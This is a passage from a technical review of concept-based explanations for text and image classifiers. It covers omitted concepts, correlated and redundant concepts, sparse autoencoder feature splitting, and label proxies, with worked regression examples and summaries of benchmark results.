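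In logistic regression, a missing concept can also change the weights of the listed concepts even if it is uncorrelated with all of them. Suppose a listed concept adds 1 to the log-odds of a positive label and a missing one adds 4, the intercept is −2, and each concept is present in half of the reviews, independently of the other. The listed concept raises the probability from 12% to 27% in reviews without the missing concept, and from 88% to 95% in reviews with it. On average it raises the probability from 50% to 61%, a difference of 0.45 in log-odds, so the regression gives it a weight of 0.45, less than half its effect on any single review.

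### Confounders in the world and in the classifier

A property can confound an explanation of the labels without confounding an explanation of a classifier. In the national parks example from Xu and colleagues, the speaker's state confounds the question of whether parks are a partisan issue. But a classifier trained to guess a speaker's party may use talk of parks, and deleting those sentences may change its guess. If so, a large weight on parks correctly explains the classifier. Adjusting that weight for the speaker's state would instead describe how parks relate to party in American politics.

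Conversely, a classifier might respond to the length of a review even though length had no influence on the diner's rating. An explanation of the classifier would then need to include length.

Explaining a text classifier's output is in one way easier than explaining a text's label. The author's mood or home state can affect the label without appearing in the text, but the classifier receives only the text, so anything that confounds an explanation of its behaviour must be in the text. *MCCE* describes how the confounding arises. The state of the world, for example how an evening at a restaurant went, influences both the listed and the unlisted concepts. All of these concepts shape the review, and the review determines the output. A listed concept is therefore associated with the output partly through the evening and the unlisted concepts, a route that causal researchers call a backdoor path.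 Editing one concept in the finished review closes this route, because the edit doesn't depend on how the evening went.

### Measuring effects with edited reviews

One needs to know the true effect to tell whether a missing concept has biased a weight. CEBaB, a dataset by Abraham and colleagues, contains restaurant reviews edited for this purpose. The originals are 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable, and the editing goals included "make the food negative" and "remove any opinion of the service".

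Each pair of texts that differ in one concept gives an individual concept effect:

$$\mathrm{Effect}(x, x') = \mathcal{N}(x') - \mathcal{N}(x)$$

Here x is a review, x′ is the version with one concept changed, and 𝒩 is the classifier. A five-star classifier returns five probabilities, so the effect is a list of five differences. An explanation method receives x and a description of the change, but not x′, and has to predict the effect. Its error is the distance between the predicted and actual effects, averaged over many pairs. The L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) depends on the size and direction of an effect, while the cosine distance depends only on its direction.

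An unlisted concept doesn't bias this measurement if the editor doesn't change it, because it is then the same in both texts. In 99% of the concept edits, at least three of five labellers labelled the edited concept with its intended value. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal, and the resulting ratings usually differed by no more than one star.

But some edits changed more than one thing. The dataset counts changing "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" as removing a negative opinion of the ambiance, and the rating went from one star to five. In another case, an editor who had to add a complaint about noise replaced "a HOTEL restaurant" with "an extremely loud restaurant", which also removed the mention of the hotel. The measured effects in such cases include the effects of the other changes.

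Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) also object in *LIBERTy* that the reviews are short and that four concepts with simple relationships are too easy a test. They built three larger benchmarks, on detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence. For each, they wrote equations for how the concepts influence one another and had a language model turn the concept values into a text. To change a concept, they set its new value, recalculated any concepts that depend on it, and had the language model write the text again with the same template, persona and random values. They tested explanation methods on five models. The best method overall searched for existing texts resembling the desired edit, but all methods had plenty of room for improvement.

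The correct answer also depends on whether a change to one concept is allowed to affect others. Suppose education influences work experience in a CV dataset. Changing the education then also changes the experience in the new CV, and the reference effect includes both changes. A regression that includes both concepts holds experience constant, so its weight on education covers only part of that effect. Leaving experience out would bring the weight closer to the reference effect. Whether omitting a concept is a mistake therefore depends on whether the question holds that concept constant.

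### Hiding concepts from a regression

The *MCCE* experiment tests omission by hiding each restaurant concept, and each pair of concepts, in turn. S-Learner, the simplest regression in the comparison, here uses only the remaining concept labels. The proposed remedy adds "pseudo-concepts", which are unnamed scores calculated from the classifier's internal activity. The table gives the average L2 error, where lower is better.

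| Classifier | Regression, one hidden | Regression, two hidden | With pseudo-concepts, one hidden | With pseudo-concepts, two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.10 | 1.29 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| RoBERTa | 1.15 | 1.30 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The regression gets worse when a second concept is missing, as expected from omitted-variable bias. The pseudo-concepts appear to reverse most of this decline. It is less clear that either change has much to do with the weights.

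The experiment has no run with all four concepts visible. Abraham and colleagues report an error of 0.74 for that case, with the same kind of regression and BERT, but the hidden concept can't account for the whole difference between 0.74 and 1.10. The two papers' figures are not comparable, because the crude baseline of substituting an unrelated review has an error for BERT of 0.81 in one paper and 1.52 in the other.

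The way *MCCE* calculates a predicted effect is a bigger problem. Write R(c) for the regression's output on the original concept scores and R(c′) for its output after the change. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, take R(c′) − R(c) as the regression's predicted effect. *MCCE* subtracts the classifier's own output instead:

$$R(c') - \mathcal{N}(x) = \underbrace{R(c') - R(c)}_{\text{predicted effect}} + \underbrace{R(c) - \mathcal{N}(x)}_{\text{misfit on the original text}}$$

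The misfit counts towards the error even if every weight is correct. Suppose the predictor is 2 food + 0.5 noise again, but food and noise are uncorrelated, so a regression on noise alone finds the correct weight of 0.5. For a review with a food score of 1 and a noise score of 0, the predictor returns 2 and the regression returns 0. Raising noise by one unit adds 0.5 to the predictor's output, and R(c′) − R(c) is also 0.5. The other formula subtracts the predictor's output instead of R(c), so it gives 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Hiding concepts makes a regression fit worse, so the rise from 1.10 to 1.29 comes from both misfit and biased weights, in unknown proportions.

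The pseudo-concepts improve the fit without correcting the weights. To construct them, the method takes a set of numbers H from the classifier's internal activity and removes everything that the listed scores C can predict linearly. The remainder Z is orthogonal to the listed scores, meaning that CᵀZ = 0. The method then regresses the classifier's output f on C and Z together. The least-squares equation for the listed weights is

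$$C^{\top}C\,\theta_C + C^{\top}Z\,\theta_Z = C^{\top}f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_C = (C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}f$$

The term with Z vanishes, and what is left is the solution without any pseudo-concepts. In the example where food and noise have a correlation of −0.5, the part of food that noise can't predict is food + 0.5 noise. If this is the pseudo-concept, the regression finds

$$f = -0.5\,\text{noise} + 2\,(\text{food} + 0.5\,\text{noise})$$

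The formula now reproduces the predictor exactly, whereas noise alone accounted for 8% of the variance. The weight on noise is still −0.5. *MCCE* presents the weights of the listed concepts as a global interpretation of the classifier, and illustrates this with BERT's weights for ambiance, service and noise. In this example, the hidden concept is food, which has the largest effect of the four on BERT's rating.

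Predictions about a single text could still improve, depending on what happens to the pseudo-concept when noise changes. If the pseudo-concept stays fixed, the predicted effect of one more unit of noise is −0.5. If the program recalculates the pseudo-concept from the new noise score, it rises by 0.5, which adds 1 to the output and brings the predicted effect to the correct +0.5. The paper's formula for a single text does recalculate the pseudo-concepts, but it uses a projection based on that text's scores alone, so this algebra doesn't guarantee the correction. The published errors don't separate better predictions of effects from better fit. Scoring each method by the difference between its own two outputs would show how much of the gain comes from better predictions of effects.

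Training on edited texts is a more direct remedy. Wu and colleagues train a copy of the classifier to take the original review and a marker for the desired change, and to return the original classifier's output for the edited review. With edits written by people, its L2 error for BERT was 0.45. When they replaced each edit with a different review that had the desired labels on all four concepts, the error was 0.63. Such a review matches the original only on the listed concepts, so everything unlisted can differ, which may explain part of the gap. In the hiding experiment, this method's error rose only from 0.98 with one concept hidden to 1.01 with two.

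A complete list wouldn't make the regression accurate either. With all four concepts, its error was 0.74, compared with 0.94 for random guessing, and adding the human edits to its training data lowered the error only to 0.73. Yet Abraham and colleagues found that the four concepts had a completeness above 0.9 for every model. This means that a small network could recover over 90% of a model's above-chance accuracy from the parts of the model's internal activity associated with those concepts. Those internal values may carry more information than three-way labels such as "positive", "negative" and "unknown". This is a form of leakage, and it can keep accuracy high when a concept is missing.

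### When the researcher can name the missing concept

When a researcher knows what is likely to confound the result, such as the topic of a text or its year of publication, Xu and colleagues let the researcher supply it as a covariate. They start from a large set of features that a sparse autoencoder has found in the texts. An ordinary lasso, a regression that sets most weights to zero, would then pick the few features that best separate two groups of texts, and a language model would describe them in words. The two proposed methods change only how the features are selected.

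One of them, the demeaned-reweighted lasso, compares texts within each covariate group by subtracting the group's average from each text's features and label. A feature that only marks the topic then becomes zero for every text, so the lasso can't select it. The method also gives more weight to texts from rare groups so that common groups don't dominate the result.

The other method, the interaction lasso, multiplies each feature by each covariate and adds the products to the regression. This lets a feature have a different weight in each group. It is meant for effects that really change direction between groups, not for constant effects that look reversed because a concept is missing. If noise raises the rating of bars and lowers the rating of quiet restaurants by the same amount, the average effect may be zero. Adding "is a bar" as another concept wouldn't reveal the pattern, because noise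 would still have a single weight.

Xu and colleagues planted known differences between groups of congressional bill summaries and tested both methods on them. In one test, the two groups covered different subtopics within each topic. Within health, for example, one covered mental health and the other the drug industry. The social-policy topics that contained the target differences were also rarer in one group than in the other. The rate r sets how often each of these topics appears in that group, and lower values make the target harder to find. The F1 score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the recovered description picks out the same new texts as the planted one.

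| Method | r = 0.50 | r = 0.35 | r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lasso | 0.394 | 0.235 | 0.230 |
| Lasso with group averages removed | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.378 |
| Demeaned-reweighted lasso | 0.533 | 0.605 | 0.534 |
| Interaction lasso | 0.280 | 0.226 | 0.211 |
| Language model given the exact contrast | 0.711 | 0.682 | 0.684 |

At r = 0.20, removing the group averages accounts for about half of the improvement over the ordinary lasso, and reweighting accounts for the rest. The interaction lasso is more general than the ordinary one but does no better. It has many more features to choose from, and most of the products are zero for most texts. Showing a language model sample texts with their covariates and asking it for the differences gave an F1 of 0.080 at r = 0.20.

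The ranking changed in the test where the planted differences switched direction in 2011. There, the interaction lasso scored 0.576, compared with 0.362 for the ordinary lasso and 0.335 for the demeaned-reweighted lasso. A researcher therefore has to judge whether such a reversal is plausible before choosing a method. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that reversals are rare in practice, and they used only the demeaned-reweighted lasso on real data.

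They applied it to congressional speeches from 2005 to 2007 and to transcripts of mathematics lessons. The covariate was whether a speech discussed policy or procedure, and, for the lessons, how much the teacher managed behaviour. The outcome for the lessons was how well the teacher dealt with pupils' errors. In the lessons, the ordinary lasso found features such as language that enforces compliance, while the new method found features such as pupils explaining concepts to one another. Two experts per dataset rated the findings that only one method had produced. The new method's findings averaged 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.50 for the ordinary lasso's, on a scale starting at 1. The difference is encouraging, but each average rests on five findings and ten ratings.

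Both methods depend on the researcher thinking of the right covariate, and Xu and colleagues say they can't correct for one nobody supplied. The methods also explain differences between groups of texts, so applying them to a classifier would require replacing the true labels with the classifier's outputs.

### Using the label to remove a confounder

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, proposed an earlier method that doesn't require anyone to name the confounder. They tested it on synthetic data and photographs of birds, not on text. They were concerned that a photograph's background or lighting can affect both the image and the concept scores people assign it. Reflections in one photograph of a pelagic cormorant led an annotator to mark the back as definitely green, a score of 1.0, while the average score for the species was 0.12.

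The method uses an instrumental variable, an idea from economics. An instrument is correlated with the quantity of interest but independent of the confounder, so the part of the quantity it predicts is free of confounding. Bahadori and Heckerman use the label as the instrument and predict each concept score from it alone, which for birds means taking the species average. A network then learns to predict these averages from the image, and another model predicts the species from the network's outputs. The cormorant's new score for a green back was 0.11.

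On the bird photographs, the correct species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3% of images, up from 39.5%. In the synthetic data, where the true concepts were known, the ordinary method stayed biased no matter how much data it received, while the new method came closer to the truth.

The method makes the strong assumptions that the confounder is independent of the label, that the label causes the concepts, and that the confounder shifts the concept scores by addition. These are reasonable for birds, since the species largely determines the colour of the back and the lighting doesn't depend on the species. But in restaurant reviews, the food influences the rating, so if food is the missing concept, the confounder and the label are not independent. The causal direction is also doubtful, because a good meal leads to a high rating, not the other way round.

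Averaging by label also causes a problem for text. When the only labels are "positive" and "negative", each concept has just two averages, compared with up to 200 in a dataset of 200 bird species. The averaged scores for food, service and noise are then all perfectly correlated with the label and with one another, so no regression on them could distinguish the concepts. Even with many labels, averaging discards real differences within a class, such as an individual bird with an unusual back.

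### How much omission a result can withstand

If nobody can name or remove the missing concept, an analyst can still ask how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, do this for the effect of one property of a text, such as internet slang, on how readers respond. They need to hold the rest of the text constant, and have to represent it by a limited set of scores that inevitably omits something. They adapt a bound on the resulting bias:

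$$|\text{bias}| \le s\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

Here s is the typical error in predicting the outcome from the available scores. ν grows when those scores nearly determine whether a text has the property of interest, because there are then few comparable texts with and without it. The analyst chooses C_Y and C_D, which are assumptions about how much the omitted information would add to predictions of the outcome and the property, respectively. The robustness value is the size of the estimated effect divided by s × ν. If C_Y × C_D is below this value, the omission can't change the sign of the effect.

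For the invented predictor with food left out, the estimate for noise is −0.5, s is 1.73 and ν is 1, so the robustness value is 0.29. Food has a C_Y of 1, because it explains everything that noise leaves unexplained, and a C_D of 0.58. Their product is twice the robustness value, so an analyst who allowed for an omission as strong as food would not trust the sign of the estimate.

Lin and colleagues checked their estimates on Amazon reviews with an artificial outcome, which they calculated from ten categories of words plus random noise. They estimated each category's effect while including between two and nine of the others, and their estimates became more accurate as they included more categories. This test was favourable because only those nine other categories could be missing. A more detailed representation of the text usually lowers s but can raise ν. On a second dataset, one very detailed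 representation had a ν far above the rest.

That second dataset contains Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial provides the true difference. To judge how strong a plausible omission would be, Lin and colleagues removed word categories that seemed relevant, such as exercise and healing, and measured how much each removal reduced explanatory power. No omission of that strength would have reversed the sign of the estimate, but the sign was still uncertain because the 95% confidence interval included zero.

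An analyst could do the same calculation for a classifier by replacing the readers' response with the classifier's output. But removing known concepts is a reliable way to judge the danger of a missing one only if the missing concept is no stronger than they are. An analyst who listed only service, ambiance and noise would judge the danger by those three, although the missing concept, food, changes BERT's rating more than any of them.

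## When a list is long or its concepts overlap

A longer list helps protect against a missing confounder, and language models can produce one easily. But a long list usually contains several names for the same property and many concepts that the classifier doesn't respond to. Both can change the weights and the ranking a reader takes from them, even though the classifier stays the same.

### Two names for one property

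Suppose a list contains "praises the food" and "praises the cooking", and the two scores are equal for 98 of 100 reviews. A predictor returns 2 if a review praises the food and 0 otherwise. Weights of 2 on food and 0 on cooking reproduce it exactly. Weights of 0 and 2, or 1 and 1, give the same output for those 98 reviews. On the other two, the first pair is off by 2 and the second by 1, and a few scoring errors could easily hide these differences. If the scores were always equal, any weights that sum to 2 would fit perfectly, even 5 and −3.

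A penalty on large weights then determines the choice between them. The lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares.

| Weights on food and cooking | Lasso penalty | Ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 and −3 | 8 | 34 |

The ridge penalty is smallest for the even split. The lasso penalty is the same for the first three rows, so tiny differences in fit determine the weights, and the lasso often keeps one concept and drops the other.

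The penalty does not take into account which concept the predictor uses. If the two scores are standardised with a correlation of 0.95, and the output is still 2 × food, minimising half the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights gives weights of 1.9 for food and 0 for cooking. Replacing the absolute weights with half the squared weights gives 1.28 and 0.62, so ridge assigns about a third of the total weight to a concept the predictor does not use.

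The lasso was right here because one score was exactly what the predictor used. More often, both scores are noisy measurements of the same thing. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved for a simple case that the lasso tends to select either of two equally good measurements with equal probability, then adds a different variable before the second measurement, provided that variable isn't much less important. A new sample of reviews could therefore replace "food" with "cooking" in the explanation. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, described neurons in image networks as weighted sums of concepts. Using a penalty that was 99% lasso, they found it hard or unstable to get down to about five concepts per neuron, so they added a search that chooses one concept at a time. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection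 via the elastic net*, mixed the lasso and ridge penalties so that strongly correlated variables tend to enter or leave the formula together.

For near-synonyms, how the weight is split between the two concepts matters less than the different weights would imply. An editor can hardly add praise for the food without also praising the cooking, so (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) agree about almost every edit a person could make. The two weights sum to 2 in all three cases, and reporting that sum is safer than reporting either weight alone. Food and service are different, because an editor can easily change one without the other.

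Some systems delete duplicates before fitting. *Concept Flow Models* (2026), a method for images, drops a concept if the numerical representation of its wording has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of an earlier concept. The order of the list therefore determines which of two similar names the reader sees. Ranjbar and colleagues instead penalise squared correlations between their learned dimensions during training. Deleting concepts because their scores are highly correlated is riskier than deleting them because their wording is similar. If praise for food and praise for service usually occur together, it could remove service from the list and leave the analysis without a confounder it needs.

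Without such measures, a long explanation may repeat the same idea in several entries. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) sorts a large vocabulary for images into 120 groups of related words. The 25 most active concepts for a class came from a median of 16 groups, and from a median of 9 when the researchers removed the part of the method that adjusts each concept's contribution.

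### Splitting one concept into several

Suppose a predictor adds 2 to the log-odds of a positive label if a review praises the food and 1.5 if it praises the service. In a collection where 60% of reviews praise the food and 50% praise the service, food contributes 1.2 on average and service 0.75, so food ranks first. A second vocabulary replaces "praises the food" with praise for meat, for fish, for vegetarian dishes and for desserts. Each review that praises the food praises exactly one of these, and each kind of praise appears in 15% of reviews. All four concepts get a weight of 2 and every prediction stays the same, but each concept contributes only 0.3 on average, so service now ranks first.

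In this example, splitting lowers the average contributions but not the weights. If the food score were instead the average of four dish scores, the weights would also fall, from 2 to 0.5 each. Either way, the new list is a translation of the old one, but a reader who looks only at the top concept would get a different answer from each list.

Splitting has a similar effect on methods that rank concepts by how often the lasso selects them. Stability selection runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and counts the selections. If the lasso picks one of ten equally good measurements at random each time, it selects each one in about a tenth of the runs, however important the underlying property is. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 observations with ten such measurements, ten weaker but relevant variables and 80 irrelevant ones. Many of the weaker variables ranked above the ten measurements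 of the most important property. They propose counting how often the lasso selects at least one member of a group, which requires someone to know or estimate the groups.

With sparse autoencoders, the researcher chooses how many features to learn, and choosing a larger number often splits existing features into narrower ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a well-known case in which a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate features for its digits, letters and ASCII characters. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Leask and colleagues found that when they doubled the number of features, only a third of the features in the larger set represented new concepts. The general feature can also remain but stop responding to some of the cases its name covers. For example, a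 feature named "punctuation" might no longer respond to commas once a separate comma feature exists.

The finer features may not be the network's real units. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues that the method's own assumptions would make it split a hierarchy of concepts even if they were not, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) found no study establishing that the parts of a reported split have distinct causal roles. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that individual features depend on the random seed used in training, while the subspaces they span (all the weighted sums of a group of features) are reproducible.

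Liu and Deng (2026) show in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that when a feature splits into two that carry shares α and 1 − α of what it used to carry, their scores before normalisation are α and 1 − α times the original. Both may then fall below a fixed cutoff that the original passed. They suggest splitting as one reason why only 9.75% of features passed a test of influence on the next layer in Llama-3.1-8B, against 53.82% in Gemma-2-9B. The Llama model's autoencoder had twice as many features, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

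### Adding irrelevant concepts

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, studied lists with many irrelevant concepts, using image classifiers. In their analysis, one concept is relevant and gets a weight of 1. The other K − 1 are irrelevant, but random error in their detectors gives each a weight drawn from a normal distribution around zero. The relevant concept ranks first if all the others stay below 1. If their weights all have the same standard deviation s, the probability of this is

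$$P = \Phi(1/s)^{K-1}$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With s = 0.5, Φ(2) is 0.977, so the relevant concept ranks first 79% of the time against ten irrelevant concepts and 32% of the time against 50.

The derivation has a gap because it calculates each weight separately. In this setup, the relevant concept's score reproduces the output exactly, so a regression on all the concepts together would give that concept a weight of 1 and the others 0.

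The conclusion does hold for a joint regression if there are few texts and unlisted properties also affect the output. Suppose the output depends on one listed concept with a weight of 1, and on unlisted properties that add variation with a standard deviation of 2. All the scores are standardised and uncorrelated, and the analyst has 100 texts. With nine irrelevant concepts on the list, the largest of their weights will typically be about 0.4 in absolute size. With 79, it will be about 1.2, so an irrelevant concept will often rank first. A longer list makes every weight less precise and gives more chances for one to be large by accident. With 10,000 texts, the largest of the 79 weights would be about 0.05. An analyst explaining an existing classifier can run it on as many texts as the budget for concept scoring allows.

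To test the effect of longer lists, Piratla and colleagues trained small networks to tell cars from planes in pictures with a letter pasted in one corner. They began with 12 relevant concepts, such as headlights, wings and the letters, then added as many as 50 animal names. Two existing regression methods ranked the relevant concepts lower as the list grew, while Piratla and colleagues' own method still ranked them highly.

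Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, ran a larger test with simulated images for which they knew each concept's true importance. In the layer just before the output, lengthening the list from 5 to 100 concepts raised the error of all seven existing methods to between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the error of their new method stayed near 0.20. But at the output, with 30 concepts and 500 images, a standard regression measure (the variance that a concept explains beyond all the others) had an error of 0.14, slightly lower than the new method's 0.15. This is encouraging for post-hoc explanations, which usually explain only the output.

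### Huge weights that cancel

Two concepts can each have almost nothing to do with a predictor's output and still reproduce it exactly. Piratla and colleagues construct such a case. Let p be the output and q an unrelated property, such as a review's length. Two listed concepts, perhaps "detailed" and "thorough", mostly measure q but overlap slightly with p:

$$c_1 = \beta_1 p + (1-\beta_1)\,q, \qquad c_2 = \beta_2 p + (1-\beta_2)\,q$$

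To eliminate q, multiply the first equation by 1 − β₂ and the second by 1 − β₁, then subtract:

$$(1-\beta_2)\,c_1 - (1-\beta_1)\,c_2 = (\beta_1-\beta_2)\,p$$

Dividing by β₁ − β₂ gives the weights:

$$\theta_1 = \frac{1-\beta_2}{\beta_1-\beta_2}, \qquad \theta_2 = -\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\beta_1-\beta_2}$$

With overlaps of 0.10 and 0.05, the weights are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and −0.90/0.05 = −18. The first term is 1.9p + 17.1q and the second is −0.9p − 17.1q, so they add up to p. Piratla and colleagues print the second weight without its minus sign. With +18, the sum would be 2.8p + 34.2q, which is mostly q.

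If p and q are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the two concepts correlate at 0.998 with each other, but only at 0.11 and 0.05 with the output. They are near-duplicates, and the regression uses the small difference between them. Swapping the two overlaps would swap the weights, so a small error in measuring the overlaps can reverse the signs of both weights.

Piratla and colleagues argue that both weights should be near zero, but that depends on how exact the scores are. With perfect scores, weights of 19 and −18 correctly predict the effect of every edit, and near-zero weights would not. But if p and q have a standard deviation of 1 and each concept score has an independent error of 0.1, the errors in the output have a standard deviation of 2.6, larger than the variation being explained. Scores from people or language models are rarely exact enough for such a formula.

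A ridge penalty removes the huge weights. Adding 0.01 times the sum of squared weights to the mean squared error reduces them to 2.4 and −2.2. Multiplying the sum by 1 instead reduces them to 0.05 and 0.002, but the formula then explains less than 1% of the variation in the output. An analyst should report that percentage alongside the weights, because otherwise a reader might think the predictor uses neither property, when the list is too poor to explain the predictor.

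### Smaller weights for uncertain scores

The method of Piratla and colleagues, U-ACE, gives each concept its own penalty. It is Bayesian, so it starts from an assumption about the weights and updates it with data. The assumption is that every weight is probably near zero, and especially so for concepts with uncertain scores. The most probable weights then minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(f(x_i) - \sum_k \theta_k\, m_k(x_i)\Big)^2 + \tau \sum_k \epsilon_k^2\,\theta_k^2$$

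Here f(xᵢ) is the classifier's output for image i, mₖ(xᵢ) is the estimated score on concept k, εₖ is the average uncertainty of that score, and τ sets the overall strength of the penalty. If εₖ were the same for every concept, this would be ordinary ridge regression.

To estimate the uncertainty, the method first uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how well each concept's name fits each image. It then checks how well the classifier's internal activity can reproduce those scores. A poor match gives the concept a large εₖ and a small weight, because a classifier probably doesn't use a concept it doesn't represent.

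In one test, a network had to separate red and green images from blue and white ones, and every concept in the list covered a colour from each group, such as "red or blue". An existing regression method gave "red or blue" a weight of −75.4 and "blue or red" a weight of +21.9, although the two phrases mean the same thing. U-ACE gave them weights of 0.1 and 0.

Results with ordinary photographs are less clear. Piratla and colleagues used U-ACE to explain a scene classifier with about 730 concepts and compared the resulting rankings with those from a regression on human concept labels. The average difference in rank, as a fraction of the list's length, was 0.09 on one image collection and 0.11 on another, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the two existing regression methods. But a stronger penalty reduced the difference for one of those methods to 0.12 and 0.11. On bird photographs with 112 concepts,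 an average of only 1.34 of U-ACE's top ten concepts were also in the top ten from human labels. The averages were 1.18 and 1.02 for the two regression methods and 1.68 for TCAV, an older method that learns concepts from labelled examples.

### The same classifier with different data and settings

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential study that also used images, explained one scene classifier once with each of two collections of concept-labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. With ADE20k, a lasso regression explained "hockey arena" using concepts such as grandstand, goal and ice rink. With Pascal, it used plaything and road. For "corn field", the concepts changed from field, plant, sky and streetlight to tire, sky, dog, water and signboard. A different method, which names individual neurons, gave 60 of 123 neurons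 very different names with the two collections.

The classifier was the same each time, but the frequency of each concept and the correlations between concepts differed. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The available labels may also differ between the collections, so some of the change could come from the concept list. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using data similar to the classifier's training data.

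Rane and colleagues have since isolated the effect of correlations, again with images. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without an artificial microscope border, so it couldn't have learned to rely on the border. They then tested it on pictures where the border often accompanied melanoma. As the correlation between border and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a common method that tests whether a concept can be read from the network's activity still gave the border up to 12% of the total importance. Their own method, which accounts for the other concepts and the label, kept it below 1% in the last two layers.

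Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they explain. They trained linear detectors for the concepts and measured precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. Median precision was 7.6% for scene concepts and 37.5% for the scenes, and 2.3% for bird concepts and 65.9% for the species. One explanation of "bathroom" (43.3% precision) used toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). A network that can barely detect screen doors is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by them, so the weight on "screen door" probably reflects a correlation.

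Even with the same photographs, the explanation depends on technical settings. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explained a scene classifier in six ways, using three kinds of concept score (yes/no labels, probabilities or unrestricted numbers) and matching either the classifier's full output or only its predicted class. Two explanations of the same class shared a median of one of their ten most important concepts when the classifier had 16 or 365 scene classes, and two when it only separated indoor from outdoor scenes.

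Those figures somewhat overstate the effect of the settings, because the team removed correlated concepts separately for each kind of score and so started from different lists. But the different lists can't explain the result for "bedroom" with yes/no labels. The top three concepts were bed, building and pillow when the explanation had to match the full output, and cap, buffet and saucepan when it had to match only the predicted class. The explanations also fitted the full output to very different degrees, so they weren't equally good accounts of the classifier.

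### How many concepts people can use

The often-cited limit of 32 concepts also comes from the 2022 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. They recruited 125 people online and asked them to mark which listed concepts appeared in a photograph, then choose which of four classes the classifier had predicted. A program used the marks to calculate a score for each class. Another group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

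| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct class | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The study used only photographs for which marking every concept correctly would have given the right class, so the mistakes came from people missing or misjudging concepts. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64.

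The 32-concept limit is based on people's preferences and the work of finding each concept in a picture, not on evidence that understanding breaks down there. The share of correct classes hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody did the task with more. In many text explanations, a language model has already identified the concepts, and the reader only has to interpret the result. Even so, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites 32 as a strict upper bound.

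Later work supports shorter lists for other reasons. *Clarity* (2026) describes a landscape photograph with 13 correct concepts. One model selected 20 concepts, of which 10 were correct, while another selected 54, of which only 11 were correct. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), which also studied images, found that several methods for discovering concepts described the classifier hardly better, or worse, as the number of concepts grew.

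The closest evidence for text comes from *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), which varied the number of learned concepts from 10 to 50. Classification performance barely changed, but above 20 the concepts became less meaningful and less distinct. Even with 20, only a little over half were clearly meaningful. These ratings of the concepts don't test whether readers could predict the classifier's behaviour, and nobody seems to have repeated the 125-person experiment with texts.

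## When the label enters through a concept

Readers prefer short explanations, and the easiest way to shorten one without losing accuracy is to include a label proxy, which is a concept that nearly repeats the label. For example, "the reviewer is satisfied overall" will usually predict a positive rating better than praise for the food or the service, but it explains little about why a model classified the review as positive.

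The label can also enter through the scores. A review's score for "complains about noise" may partly depend on whether the review is positive, and a formula can then use that information even though the concept mentions only noise. Rereading the list of concepts can't reveal this problem, though it can reveal a label proxy.

### Why selection favours a restatement

Suppose a predictor's output is f = food + service, where the two scores are independent and standardised. Someone adds "the reviewer is satisfied overall" to the list, and its score happens to be the standardised sum of the other two. The sum has a standard deviation of √2, so the new score is (food + service)/√2, and there are two exact ways to write the output:

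$$f = 1\cdot\text{food} + 1\cdot\text{service} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\text{overall}$$

Using food and service takes a total weight of 2, while using the proxy takes 1.41. The lasso penalises total weight, so it gives weight to the proxy and sets food and service to zero. The proxy's advantage grows with the number of components. Nine independent and equally important components need a total weight of 9, while a concept that sums them up needs only 3.

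The ridge penalty is 2 for both versions but 1 for a mixture with weights of 0.5 on food, 0.5 on service and 0.71 on the proxy, so ridge regression produces the mixture. All three concepts stay in the explanation, but food and service lose half their weight.

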